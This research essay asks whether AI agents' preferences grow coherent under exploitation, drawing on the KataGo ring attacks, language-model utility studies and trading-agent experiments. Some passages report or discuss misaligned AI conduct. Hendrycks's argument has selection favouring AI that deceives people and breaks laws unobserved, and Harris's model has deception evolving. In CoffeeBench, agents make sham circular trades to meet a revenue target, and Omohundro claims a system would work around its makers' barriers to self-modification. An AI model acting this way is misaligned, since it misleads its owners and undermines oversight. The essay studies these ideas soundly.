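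The researchers repeated the attack on the protected program and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games against the unprotected program at ten million visits, a setting at which each move takes over an hour on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

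One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90 per cent of the time. But the adversary itself loses to amateurs. So KataGo beats people, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. These results form a circle, as the coffee drinker's preferences do, but KataGo's own preferences are not circular.

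KataGo lost these games because it misjudged the position. It was typically more than 99 per cent sure of winning for most of a game, and often recognised the danger only one move before it lost the ring. An expected utility maximiser that assigned a utility of 1 to a win and 0 to a loss would make the same mistake if it misjudged the ring in the same way. These experiments therefore test whether training removes weaknesses that adversaries exploit, but not whether it removes incoherent preferences.

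### How far defences generalise

In December 2022 KataGo began to practise more against the ring attack in training, starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits.

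Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. In one, they repeated a cycle nine times, training an adversary against the latest defender and then the defender against that adversary. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas, and its developer had suggested that this caused the trouble with large rings.

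| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
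| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence had failed against a newly trained attack. After nine rounds, the defender could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but a separately trained adversary, which had used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, still beat it four times in five at 512 visits. The defence worked better at 4,096 visits, where the same adversary won only 4 per cent of games. But the rings differed in ways that matter little to a human player, and Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against all of them.

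Changing the network further may help. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that combining transformer layers with the more usual kind greatly reduced the ring adversary's average success rate, which had been about 70 per cent. According to Tseng and colleagues, the combined network was still vulnerable to some ring positions.

Later experiments with other games also show that strong or well-trained agents can keep serious weaknesses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares self-play agents with programs that know the best move in every position of Connect Four and Chomp, and points out that an agent can win most of its games without playing perfectly. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of an agent's available moves, mostly in small versions of poker. In a game with 50 states, choosing which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random,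 and in a game with 5,531 states it did 4.8 times as much. Longer training didn't help the agents recover.

Some training methods make agents harder to exploit. *GARIP* (2026) tests a method that keeps an agent close to a running average of its earlier play. The researchers measured the result in four board games by freezing the agent and training a new opponent to beat it. The method helped in games where ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies, so better training can remove some of the weaknesses that self-play leaves.

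If preferences behaved like Go positions, a system that had learned not to pay to trade around a circle of coffees might still pay to trade around a circle of teas. But preferences may be easier to repair, because one general rule, such as never paying for what you could keep for free, covers coffee, tea and everything else. In Go, too, the researchers' rule about passing completely stopped the passing attack, while training against particular rings left the system vulnerable to others. The results are therefore a stronger warning about relying on training examples than about relying on rules that a designer can write down.

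### Developers who look for weaknesses first

People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited these weaknesses before. The researchers found them by searching for them, and KataGo's developers began to repair the ring weakness before it had harmed ordinary users much, whereas natural selection could have acted on it only after it caused losses.

This process, in which developers anticipate an agent's weaknesses, lies between blind selection and the self-repair that Omohundro expected. The developer decides which weaknesses matter, and the agent's preferences may have little influence on that decision.

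Suppose a shopping agent's circular preferences cost each of its million users 10 pounds a year, and the developer could correct them for 100,000 pounds. Together the users lose 10 million pounds a year, far more than the correction would cost. But if only one user in a thousand notices and leaves, and each was paying the developer 50 pounds a year, the developer loses 50,000 pounds in the first year and may decide to do nothing. Adversaries put pressure on developers only to the extent that competition, complaints or the law make developers pay for users' losses.

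Developers also have to make trade-offs when they defend a system. KataGo's team used only a fraction of 1 per cent of its training games for ring positions, to preserve the program's strength in normal play. Tseng and colleagues cared more about robustness, and in their nine rounds the defender played 18 per cent of its training games against an adversary.

Searching for weaknesses can take much more computing power than correcting them. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Exploiters face similar search costs, which determined how many victims remained in the earlier model. Tools that make searching easier will help both sides. A developer who uses them first can remove the weaknesses that exploiters would have found with the same tools, though exploiters may find others with different tools. Human ingenuity alone may not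 be enough to find weaknesses, since none of the attacks that Wang and colleagues designed by hand worked well against the version of KataGo with the passing rule.

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on its developer's behalf, usually looks for ways to make a language model reveal secrets, break its rules or help with something dangerous. These attacks often succeed through deception or gaps in the model's training, so testers learn little from them about whether its preferences are coherent. A developer who wanted coherence could test for it directly by offering the agent thousands of money pumps before release and training it to refuse them. This would resemble the experiments in which repeated pumping made people more consistent, with the advantage that every later copy of the agent would keep what it had learned. But developers may also want agents to violate some of the axioms.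 Some researchers, for example, train agents to have no preference about when they are switched off.

### Does AI evolve?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI whatever individual developers intend. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. Hendrycks argued that AI meets these conditions because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of successful ones. He expects competition between firms and between armies to favour selfish systems, which deceive people and gain power. For example, an agent willing to break the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that always obeys the law.

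Selfish agents can be as coherent as generous ones, so even if Hendrycks is right that selection favours selfishness, that doesn't support Omohundro's claim that selection makes preferences coherent. Hendrycks's argument matters here because, if it is right, AI agents would face the selection that Omohundro's argument requires.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but think this establishes very little. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, small random changes accumulate over generations, and each individual inherits its traits from one or two parents. AI developers make large, deliberate changes, can predict some of the effects, and borrow ideas from many systems at once, including their rivals'. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more a process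 is directed by intelligent planning, the less it resembles natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with the breeding of domestic animals. Breeders can select for docility and obedience, and firms in a ruthless market may do the same if customers want obedient machines. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection could favour those that fought hardest to survive, which would gravely endanger people.

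Domestication could also weaken selection for coherence. A farmer who fences out wolves protects the sheep that would have been worst at escaping them. Similarly, a firm that limits an AI agent's spending, checks its purchases and bans dishonest sellers protects agents with exploitable preferences. Their losses are smaller, so the firm has less reason to change them. A feral system would lose this protection, so adversaries could exert much more pressure on it.

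Whether selection favours anything in particular becomes less certain when AI systems design their own successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from a result that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Without mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\bar f}$$

where $f$ is an individual's fitness and $\bar f$ the population's average. If half the individuals have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises to 2.5.

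A system that designs its successor may change almost everything in one step, so this result no longer applies. In Harris's model, each program proposes programs that have never existed before, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people give its descendants. Fitness can fall towards zero if each program designs only one successor and each successor is worse than the last, because there is no better program to select.

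A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, the first lineage is twice as large as the second. After three, the sizes are 2 and 2.25, and the second lineage eventually takes over. Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor per generation its lineage exponent, which is 1 for the first lineage and 1.5 for the second.

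He proves that fitness will approach the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which starts a line of descendants just like it. If each program has only a fixed chance $\eta$ of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, the long-run growth factor is guaranteed only to be at least $\eta$ times the highest reachable fitness. With $\eta=0.1$ and a highest fitness of 10, the guaranteed factor is 1.

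Even when selection works, it favours whatever earns computing power. If people reward real ability but programs can also gain by deceiving them, Harris finds that both ability and deception will evolve. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement. If the tasks included money pumps, programs that resisted them would have more descendants. If they didn't, circular preferences could persist unless they made a program or its descendants worse at something else that people reward.

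Harris's programs don't communicate, and they don't change how they design successors in response to other AI systems or to people. An adversary could therefore affect a program in this model only by causing people to give its descendants less computing power, and people would have to notice the damage first.

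## How coherent are today's AI agents, and how are they exploited?

Researchers who call an AI model coherent may mean that its choices are transitive and fit a utility function, that it gives the same answer when someone rewords the question, or that its mistakes are systematic rather than random. Only the first meaning comes close to the four axioms. A model can do well by one standard and badly by another. For example, a model that always picks the first option makes perfectly systematic mistakes, but it changes its choice when someone swaps the options.

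### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 language models to choose between two possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to reply with A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event. Their 500 events make 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked each model about only the pairs that looked most informative.

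They then looked for a utility function that could explain the answers. They assumed that the utility of each event varies around an average from one occasion to the next. Let $d$ be the average utility of event $x$ minus that of event $y$, and let $v$ be the sum of their variances. The model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one event's average utility is 1 higher than another's, and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better event about 76 per cent of the time.

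This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as an expected utility maximiser would. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

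The evidence on completeness is weaker. Larger models chose more consistently within each pair, and Mazeika and colleagues treated this decisiveness as a sign of completeness. But an agent that is exactly indifferent between two events also satisfies completeness, and a model that must answer A or B cannot reveal a gap in its preferences.

More recent models' choices also fit utility functions well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices set aside for testing. However, outcomes that a model said it preferred did not reliably work as incentives. Whether an agent loses money depends on how it trades, and its answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to that.

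### When the wording changes the answer

Mazeika and colleagues' most widely discussed finding was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result arose because the model had to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. It again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option.

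This result casts more doubt on the claim about GPT-4o's values than on the claim that its choices are coherent, because valuing all lives equally is coherent. But it shows that forcing a choice can create a ranking the model wouldn't otherwise express. An answer of "no preference" could also reflect indifference, a gap in the model's preferences, or a learned tendency to give answers people like. One could test for a gap by adding one life to one side of the comparison, because an indifferent agent should then prefer one of the sides.

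Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked the models to reply with a number instead of words. Neither change affects the questions' meaning, but the models' answers often shifted by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters. When asked to explain their reasoning first, the models changed several of their apparent preferences considerably.

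Prices can depend on wording too. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money they would accept on a user's behalf in return for an inconvenience, such as a wait. Asking in a language other than English nearly always raised the amount, sometimes as much as a hundredfold. Suppose an agent accepts 1 euro for a wait when asked in English, but will pay 50 euros to avoid the same wait when asked in another language. A trader can pay it 1 euro to accept the wait, then charge it 50 euros to cancel the wait, earning 49 euros. The researchers asked only about compensation, so it is not known whether models would also pay such amounts.

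A model like this may be fully coherent within each language. Studies that keep the wording fixed, or average over several wordings, can therefore find a utility function that fits well and still miss a weakness that an adversary could exploit just by changing the language or wording.

### The hot mess hypothesis

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, and that a single goal describes their behaviour less well. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. To test it informally, he asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. This hypothesis contradicts Omohundro's conclusion that advanced AI will be more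 coherent than people. But the survey only measured impressions, and people may notice more inconsistency in things they consider clever.

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to measure this in AI models. In Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, the researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

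Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has a squared error of 100, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A clock that is right on average but typically off by five minutes in either direction has a smaller squared error, 25, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1, the maximum.

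The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but when the researchers split a model's attempts at the same question into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts still had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about equally accurate.

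Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on easy and hard questions alike. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more systematic, while on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. They apparently learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

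Some methods reduce the problem. Averaging $E$ answers to the same question divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. A larger reasoning budget also helped slightly in most models, perhaps because it gave them room to correct mistakes. But averaging can't correct an action the agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

These findings are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' results. A model can rank events consistently when it answers with one letter, yet make erratic mistakes during a long programming task. Erratic answers don't have to violate an axiom either, since an expected utility maximiser that has no idea which answer is right may as well guess. But random errors become exploitable when they affect how an agent values what it trades. The woman who tossed a coin between nursing and carpentry lost money for this reason, and a long negotiation gives an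 agent many opportunities to value the same thing differently.

### Testing the axioms one at a time

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested language models much as economists test people. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The scores in the table are corrected for the models' tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list, except in the test with identical portfolios.

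| What a perfectly consistent model does | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ranks three portfolios without a circle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Is equally likely to choose either of two identical portfolios | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |

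The models therefore did well on transitivity, all scoring above 0.95 except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored lowest. Choosing between identical portfolios by position is harmless, because the user gets the same portfolio either way.

The last row tests the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, enough to move a model from choosing two portfolios equally often to choosing one of them about 94 per cent of the time. Hummingbirds and worms also change their choices when a third option appears. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings stayed fairly stable while the strength of their preferences shifted, so an adversary who adds a bad option would mostly change choices that were already close.

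Budget tests give even higher scores. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide a series of budgets between two goods, covering risk, time, gifts to others and food. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 in all four areas, compared with 0.881 for the Dutch adults and 0.941 for the Chinese supermarket customers. GPT-3.5 was much less capable than today's models, so this kind of consistency doesn't require advanced AI. As with people, a fixed habit can earn a perfect score. The tests also used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Wen (2025) later found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent.

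Prices are a harder test of coherence. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that a model's average judgements of priced offers could not come from giving each item one stable dollar value and subtracting the price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of consistency tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

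### One noisy ranking or several?

Statistical models such as Mazeika and colleagues' treat inconsistency as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The language models compared jokes by how funny they were, people by who should be sacrificed in a traffic accident, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the language models saw every pair in four wordings and both orders.

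If there is only one ranking and the noise is the same for every item, a model's choices should follow this rule whenever it chooses A over B, and B over C, at least half the time:

$$P_{AC}\ge\max(P_{AB},P_{BC})$$

If a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time, B over C 80 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, its preferences break the rule without forming a cycle. Nearly every combination of model and task broke the rule by more than chance could explain, and the violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

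Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each of them consistent. Such a model would resemble Regenwetter's professor, whose favourite meeting place depended on where she was teaching that day. In the accident dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required the equivalent of nearly five. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues point out that models learn from millions of writers with incompatible values, and then from many people who judge answers differently. But describing OLMo 3 7B's choices took nearly five rankings even for city populations, so some of the variety may come from uncertain knowledge rather than competing values.

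These results conflict less with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* than they seem to. Chawla and colleagues used a stricter rule, smaller models than the largest in the earlier study, and lists of similar items. A model is more likely to contradict itself when comparing two jokes than when comparing a pet parrot with a change in the law.

A trader who wants to exploit a person whose ranking drifts has to notice each change. An agent that draws a ranking at random for every offer is easier to exploit, because the trader never needs to know which ranking it is using. Suppose the agent ranks three coffee cups, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA or CAB, each equally likely. If a trader keeps offering to swap its A for C, its C for B and its B for A, it will accept two offers in three on average. If the trader charges 1 unit per swap, the agent loses an average of 2 units for every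 three offers. An agent that remembers its earlier trades could avoid this, but a model that starts every conversation afresh could not.

### Bets against a model's forecasts

The closest thing to a direct test of exploitation concerns beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They treated each probability as the price of a bet and calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee regardless of the stock's return.

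In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either one happening. The last number should be the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. A bookmaker can buy the two separate bets and sell the combined one. If he stakes a third of a dollar on each, he makes

$$\frac{0.8167-0.4000-0.3833}{3}\approx 0.011$$

dollars, or about a cent, for every dollar staked.

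The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate on this task. But more capable models were not always more coherent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, an older model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

Andrews and Sarkar then studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely. Randomness explained little of its incoherence, since the model gave the same answer in all five attempts 95 per cent of the time. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its forecasts less coherent, and some remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. But when the researchers asked for all 14 probabilities in one question, nearly all the incoherence disappeared. The model had no way to check a forecast against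 answers it had given in other conversations, so an adversary could exploit it by asking each question separately.

The researchers calculated the bets in this experiment but didn't place them, so nobody lost money. It also tested probabilities, and a model with contradictory forecasts may still have orderly preferences. Still, the experiment shows how easily software can search for such weaknesses. The method works without data on what the stock did, so a developer or an exploiter can use it on any set of logically connected events. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes adding a similar search to training, where an adversary looks for Dutch books against a language model. If developers adopted this, adversaries would select directly for coherent beliefs.

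### How trading agents actually lose

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, working with the firm Andon Labs, let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The instructions, which the programmer Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told Claude to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff goaded the shopkeeper, which they called Claudius, into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

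Customers exploited Claudius mainly by persuading it to give them discounts. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic. Claudius then announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days. This looks more like a failure to keep to a plan than a circular preference. Claudius also bargained badly without anyone tricking it. It didn't take up a customer's offer of 100 dollars for six cans of a soft drink that cost 15 dollars online.

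A second phase used more capable models and better tools, and the shop became profitable. But manipulation by customers remained a problem, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

Researchers at Microsoft built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where AI agents acting for customers search for businesses, negotiate with the businesses' agents and make payments. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offer quality. An agent that bargains poorly because it stops looking too soon may still have a good ranking of the offers, including those it never saw.

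An agent can give up money without being incoherent. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that language models, like people, turn down low offers unless instructed to behave as purely rational maximisers. Refusing a low offer is consistent with caring about fairness, and a reputation for refusing may bring the agent better offers.

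False information can also make trading agents lose money. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on past US stock prices while interfering with one part of the system at a time, such as the market information the agents received or their record of what they owned. Small changes led some agents to put far too much money into a few stocks and lose a large part of their portfolios. An expected utility maximiser with the same false data could have made the same trades.

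AI agents can also exploit others. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers looked for ways to abuse a market's reputation system without being told to. They often targeted the first rounds, before buyers' feedback had hurt their reputations, and tended to ignore weaknesses that offered little profit. The buyers were again vulnerable because they lacked accurate information. The study only examined weaknesses in reputation systems, so it doesn't show whether these sellers would also have searched for circular preferences.

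In one experiment, *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents running firms in a simulated coffee economy did make circular trades. Two roasters, both run by GPT-6 Astra, had to reach a revenue target of 20,000 dollars. Each sold the other 30 kilos of roasted coffee at 1,000 dollars a kilo, about 60 times the market price, and ended up with as much coffee as before and 30,000 dollars of revenue on its books. They did this in every run. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster, it refused to make the trade because the revenue would have "no real economic substance".

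Both firms wanted more revenue, and the trades gave them that. The agents' preferences weren't circular, though an observer who saw only the goods going round in a circle might mistake the trades for a money pump. If anyone loses, it is an owner who wanted profit but chose revenue as the target.

In these experiments, agents lost through persuasion, false information and poor bargaining, and none clearly lost through a preference cycle. This agrees with Bales's point that exploiters have easier methods than money pumps. But a money pump was unlikely to arise in most of the experiments. Customers pay a shop money for goods and rarely offer it a series of swaps that ends where it began. Researchers would have to include such offers to find out whether agents accept them.

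### Coherence without exploiters

In *Utility Engineering*, larger models made fewer circular choices than smaller ones, although there is no sign that developers had trained any of them against traders who exploited such choices. Red-teamers had attacked some of the models, but mainly to make them break rules. So it seems that something other than adversarial selection can make preferences less circular.

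One possible explanation is the way developers train models on human judgements. They commonly fit a scoring formula to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the model to produce answers with high scores. Those choices may be circular, but the scores can't be, so this training pushes a model towards ranking options on a single scale. Another possible explanation is that a model that understands what each option involves will make fewer accidental reversals. *Utility Engineering* compared models that differed in many ways besides size, so it can't separate these explanations.

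Buchanan and Foster showed that developers can also train a preference into a model directly, without anyone exploiting the model first. They wrote a formula for how much an investor should dislike risk, calculated how often such an investor would choose each portfolio, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match those choices. The model's choices closely matched the target on the portfolios they tested.

If the people who exploit AI agents rely mostly on persuasion and false information, this exploitation gives developers a reason to make agents more sceptical and better at bargaining, but little reason to make their preferences satisfy the coherence axioms. An AI shopkeeper that learns to check its costs and refuse unearned discounts could still have circular preferences about which snacks to stock.

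However, persuasion and incoherence overlap when an agent's valuations depend on wording. A customer who gets a lower price by giving the shopkeeper new facts has not exploited any incoherence. But if he gets it by making the same request in a friendlier way, he has found two prices for the same item, and could buy at the lower and sell at the higher. Training an agent to resist this kind of persuasion would make its valuations more stable under rewording, but mainly for the goods that customers haggle over.

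## Would an AI agent repair its own preferences before anyone exploits them?

Omohundro's claim that AI will become more coherent than people depends mostly on AI anticipating how it could be exploited. An agent that finds and removes its own weaknesses can become coherent even if no trader ever offers it a circular series of swaps.

### What anticipation requires

To remove a weakness in its preferences that nobody has exploited, an agent needs a model of its own choices, a forecast of who might exploit them, and a way to change itself or a successor. It also needs a standard by which being money-pumped counts as a loss.

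Omohundro expected powerful systems to model themselves very carefully, because a mistake in rewriting their own code could spoil everything they did afterwards. An agent with a good enough self-model can easily find circular preferences. If it strictly prefers one option in every pair, its preferences are circular exactly when at least two options win the same number of comparisons. Each of the coffee drinker's three cups beats one other cup, so those preferences are circular. Checking 100 options takes 4,950 comparisons, which is little work for a computer. Making sure that each comparison matches what the agent would really do is harder. Some language models put very different prices on the same inconvenience in different languages, so a model that checked itself only in English could miss a weakness that a trader would find in Finnish.

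If the agent predicts attacks from what has happened to AI agents in shops and simulated markets, it will expect persuasion and false information, and it may sensibly focus on defending against them.

Omohundro thought it hopeless to stop a capable system from changing itself. He said that if its makers denied it access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing itself, it could build another program to do the computations it couldn't, or add a layer of software on top of itself and change that layer. But a system will look for ways around these obstacles only if it already has a reason to change itself.

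### Does the argument assume a coherent agent?

A commenter objected in 2023 that this appeal to self-modification begs the question, because it assumes that an incoherent agent would want to change. An agent repairs its preferences only if it minds being money-pumped, and perhaps only a coherent agent would mind.

The coffee drinker shows that this isn't so. Write $(A,100)$ for holding cup A and 100 units of money. Her preferences over the trader's offers are

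$$(A,100)\prec(C,99)\prec(B,98)\prec(A,97)\prec(A,100)$$

where $\prec$ means that she prefers what stands on the right. The first three links are the swaps she pays for. The last link says only that with the same cup in her hand, she would rather have more money. She can have this preference without being able to rank the cups, so even someone with circular tastes in coffee can see that a full round has cost her 3 units.

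Her dislike of losing money is also one of the preferences in the circle, though, so she could break the circle by giving that up instead. She has a reason to keep it, because money buys other things. If 3 units would buy her a book, she can't stop caring about 3 units without changing her preferences about books and everything else on sale. Reversing her preference between two cups would change much less. An agent that cared only about coffee wouldn't have this reason to keep its preference for money.

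Even with this standard, she doesn't know when to stop swapping. She would rather make one swap than none, two than one, and three than two, but she would rather make none than three, so every plan is worse than some other plan. She can tell that a full round of swaps is a waste, but she can't work out from this which cup to prefer.

The basic resources that Omohundro listed, such as time and free energy, might serve as the common measure for machines. An agent that prefers more computing time to less, other things being equal, can recognise when a circle of choices wastes that time, whatever else is wrong with its preferences.

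Some agents have no such measure. Suppose the trader adds a short poem to every swap. The coffee drinker likes poems, but she can't say whether three of them are worth more or less than 3 units of money. After a full round she has her old cup, three poems and 97 units, and no preference between this and what she had at the start. She hasn't lost anything by her own preferences, so she isn't the victim of a money pump and sees nothing to repair. The poems cost the trader nothing to write, so he can go on until he has all her money. Selection could still remove an agent like her if the agent needs money to survive, but she won't anticipate the danger.

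A more common problem may be that an agent has several goals and no settled way to compare them. Omohundro imagines a chess machine that also wants to play checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each game. He says that a system's irrationality often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational on their own. Such a system has to create a common measure for its goals, and its parts may weigh those goals differently.

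### How rational must an agent be at the start?

The AI researcher David Krueger uses the term "convergent rationality" for the idea that intelligent systems also become more rational as they learn. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), he objects that Omohundro's argument assumes a system that is already rational enough to want to improve.

Krueger's example is a program that learns to sort data into classes from labelled examples. It usually can't get every test item right, because some items are ambiguous. But if it could replace the test with one in which every item belonged to the same class, it would score 100 per cent. An agent that wanted a high score would do this. In his experience, ordinary programs of this kind don't, because they adjust their predictions and don't search for ways to change the test.

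Krueger compares self-improvement to counting. If you start at zero and keep adding one, you will pass every whole number but never reach $\omega$, the first infinite number. To reach $\omega+1$ by adding one, you have to start at $\omega$. He suspects that an imperfect agent may likewise improve itself up to some limit that it can't cross by its own efforts. He admits that this treats rationality as a single scale, which he doesn't think it is.

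In the discussion of his post, readers worked out which flaws an agent would remove. One imagined an agent that is perfectly rational except that its makers have built in complete certainty that 51 is prime, so no evidence can change its mind. When it designs a successor, it has no reason to build in the same certainty, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. The successor divides 51 by 3, gets 17, and concludes that 51 is not prime.

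An AI agent that builds a successor may correct a flaw without noticing it. If the agent wrongly believes that 51 is prime, its successor can check for itself. Circular preferences are unlikely to disappear this way, because the successor can't work out from scratch whether its maker preferred tea to coffee. If the maker wants the successor to act on its preferences, it has to pass them on, and it may pass on the circularity too.

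Other flaws change without disappearing. Another reader described an agent that only ever cares about the next hour. It will build a successor that cares only about the first hour after the successor is created, even long after that hour has passed. The successor's preferences are more consistent than its maker's because they don't change as time passes, but few people would call this an improvement.

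Krueger also mentions a limit from decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choices cause. It can do badly when others predict its behaviour and treat it accordingly, so it would like a successor that takes such predictions into account. But nothing it does now can cause a prediction that someone made last year, so it has no reason to make its successor care about old predictions, and the successor keeps part of the flaw.

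Rohin Shah replied that AI systems converge on rationality only to the extent that somebody has built them as agents with goals. Google Maps finds good routes, but it has no goal that would give it a reason to rewrite itself. Krueger agreed that people's incentives to build agents with goals are a bigger source of risk than any tendency of other systems to become such agents.

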